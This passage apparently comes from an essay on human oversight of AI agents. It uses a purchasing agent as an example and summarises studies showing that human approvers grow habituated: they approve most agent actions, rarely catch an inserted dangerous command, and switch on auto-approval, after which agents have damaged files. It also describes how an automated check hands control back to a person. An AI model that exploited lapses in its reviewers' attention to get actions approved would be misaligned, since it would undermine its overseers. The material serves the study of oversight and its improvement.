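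The purchasing firm could limit how many calls each partner can cause, but its agent would still need a rule for what to do after the limit is reached. If the agent always forgives, the partner can use up the calls and then defect freely, but if it always retaliates, the next accident may start a feud. Generous tit-for-tat, with forgiveness at or below the safe level, would avoid both problems. The firm could also charge a partner found to have defected for the cost of the enquiry, and check some months at random so that the partner can't control when a person looks.

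### People who approve by habit

Most of the available evidence from deployed agents in 2026 comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97 per cent of its requests to carry out an action. Most of these requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that people were careless.

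A controlled test gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the results to support making the automated check the default.

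Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for approval, but only 3 per cent of individual actions. The gap suggests that people look harder at larger decisions, although they may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. An employee might likewise pay more attention when asked whether to end cooperation with a partner than when asked to approve each order.

Anthropic's automated check also calls in a person when it has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. The agent then goes back to asking the user to approve its actions. Longer sessions are more likely to reach 20 blocks, but the experiment suggests that people may be least attentive by then. A better handover might pause the agent and explain what it had been trying to do.

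Coding agents also ask for help without a fixed trigger. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls are to do*, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked roughly twice as many questions on complex tasks as on simple ones. This shows that the agent responds to difficulty, but it doesn't show whether the agent asked when a person could improve the result.

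Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found signs of habituation among people doing real reviews of code written by AI agents. They followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, and the typical time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Reviewers also wrote 22 per cent fewer comments per review in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient towards all code. But the agents' code may have improved, in which case approving more of it would have been reasonable.

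Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request did not make the consequences clear. Because the reports cover only cases that went wrong, they can't show how often automatic approval causes damage. A purchasing agent's request should at least state the possible consequences, for example that retaliating may end a partnership worth 3 points a month. The employee should also see the invoices and the supplier's notice, because the agent's summary could repeat any mistake the agent has made.

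*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests checking whether reviewers are paying attention by giving them harmless test cases that contain a serious error, and blocking the action before it takes effect. It also recommends measuring how long a person takes to acknowledge a call and then to take competent control. The purchasing firm could use these measurements in the cost rule. If reviewers missed the error in one test case out of eight, and were wrong equally often about cooperating partners, asking would no longer be worthwhile, whatever the agent believed about its partner, even at a cost of 1 point. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals, which might lower the error rate.
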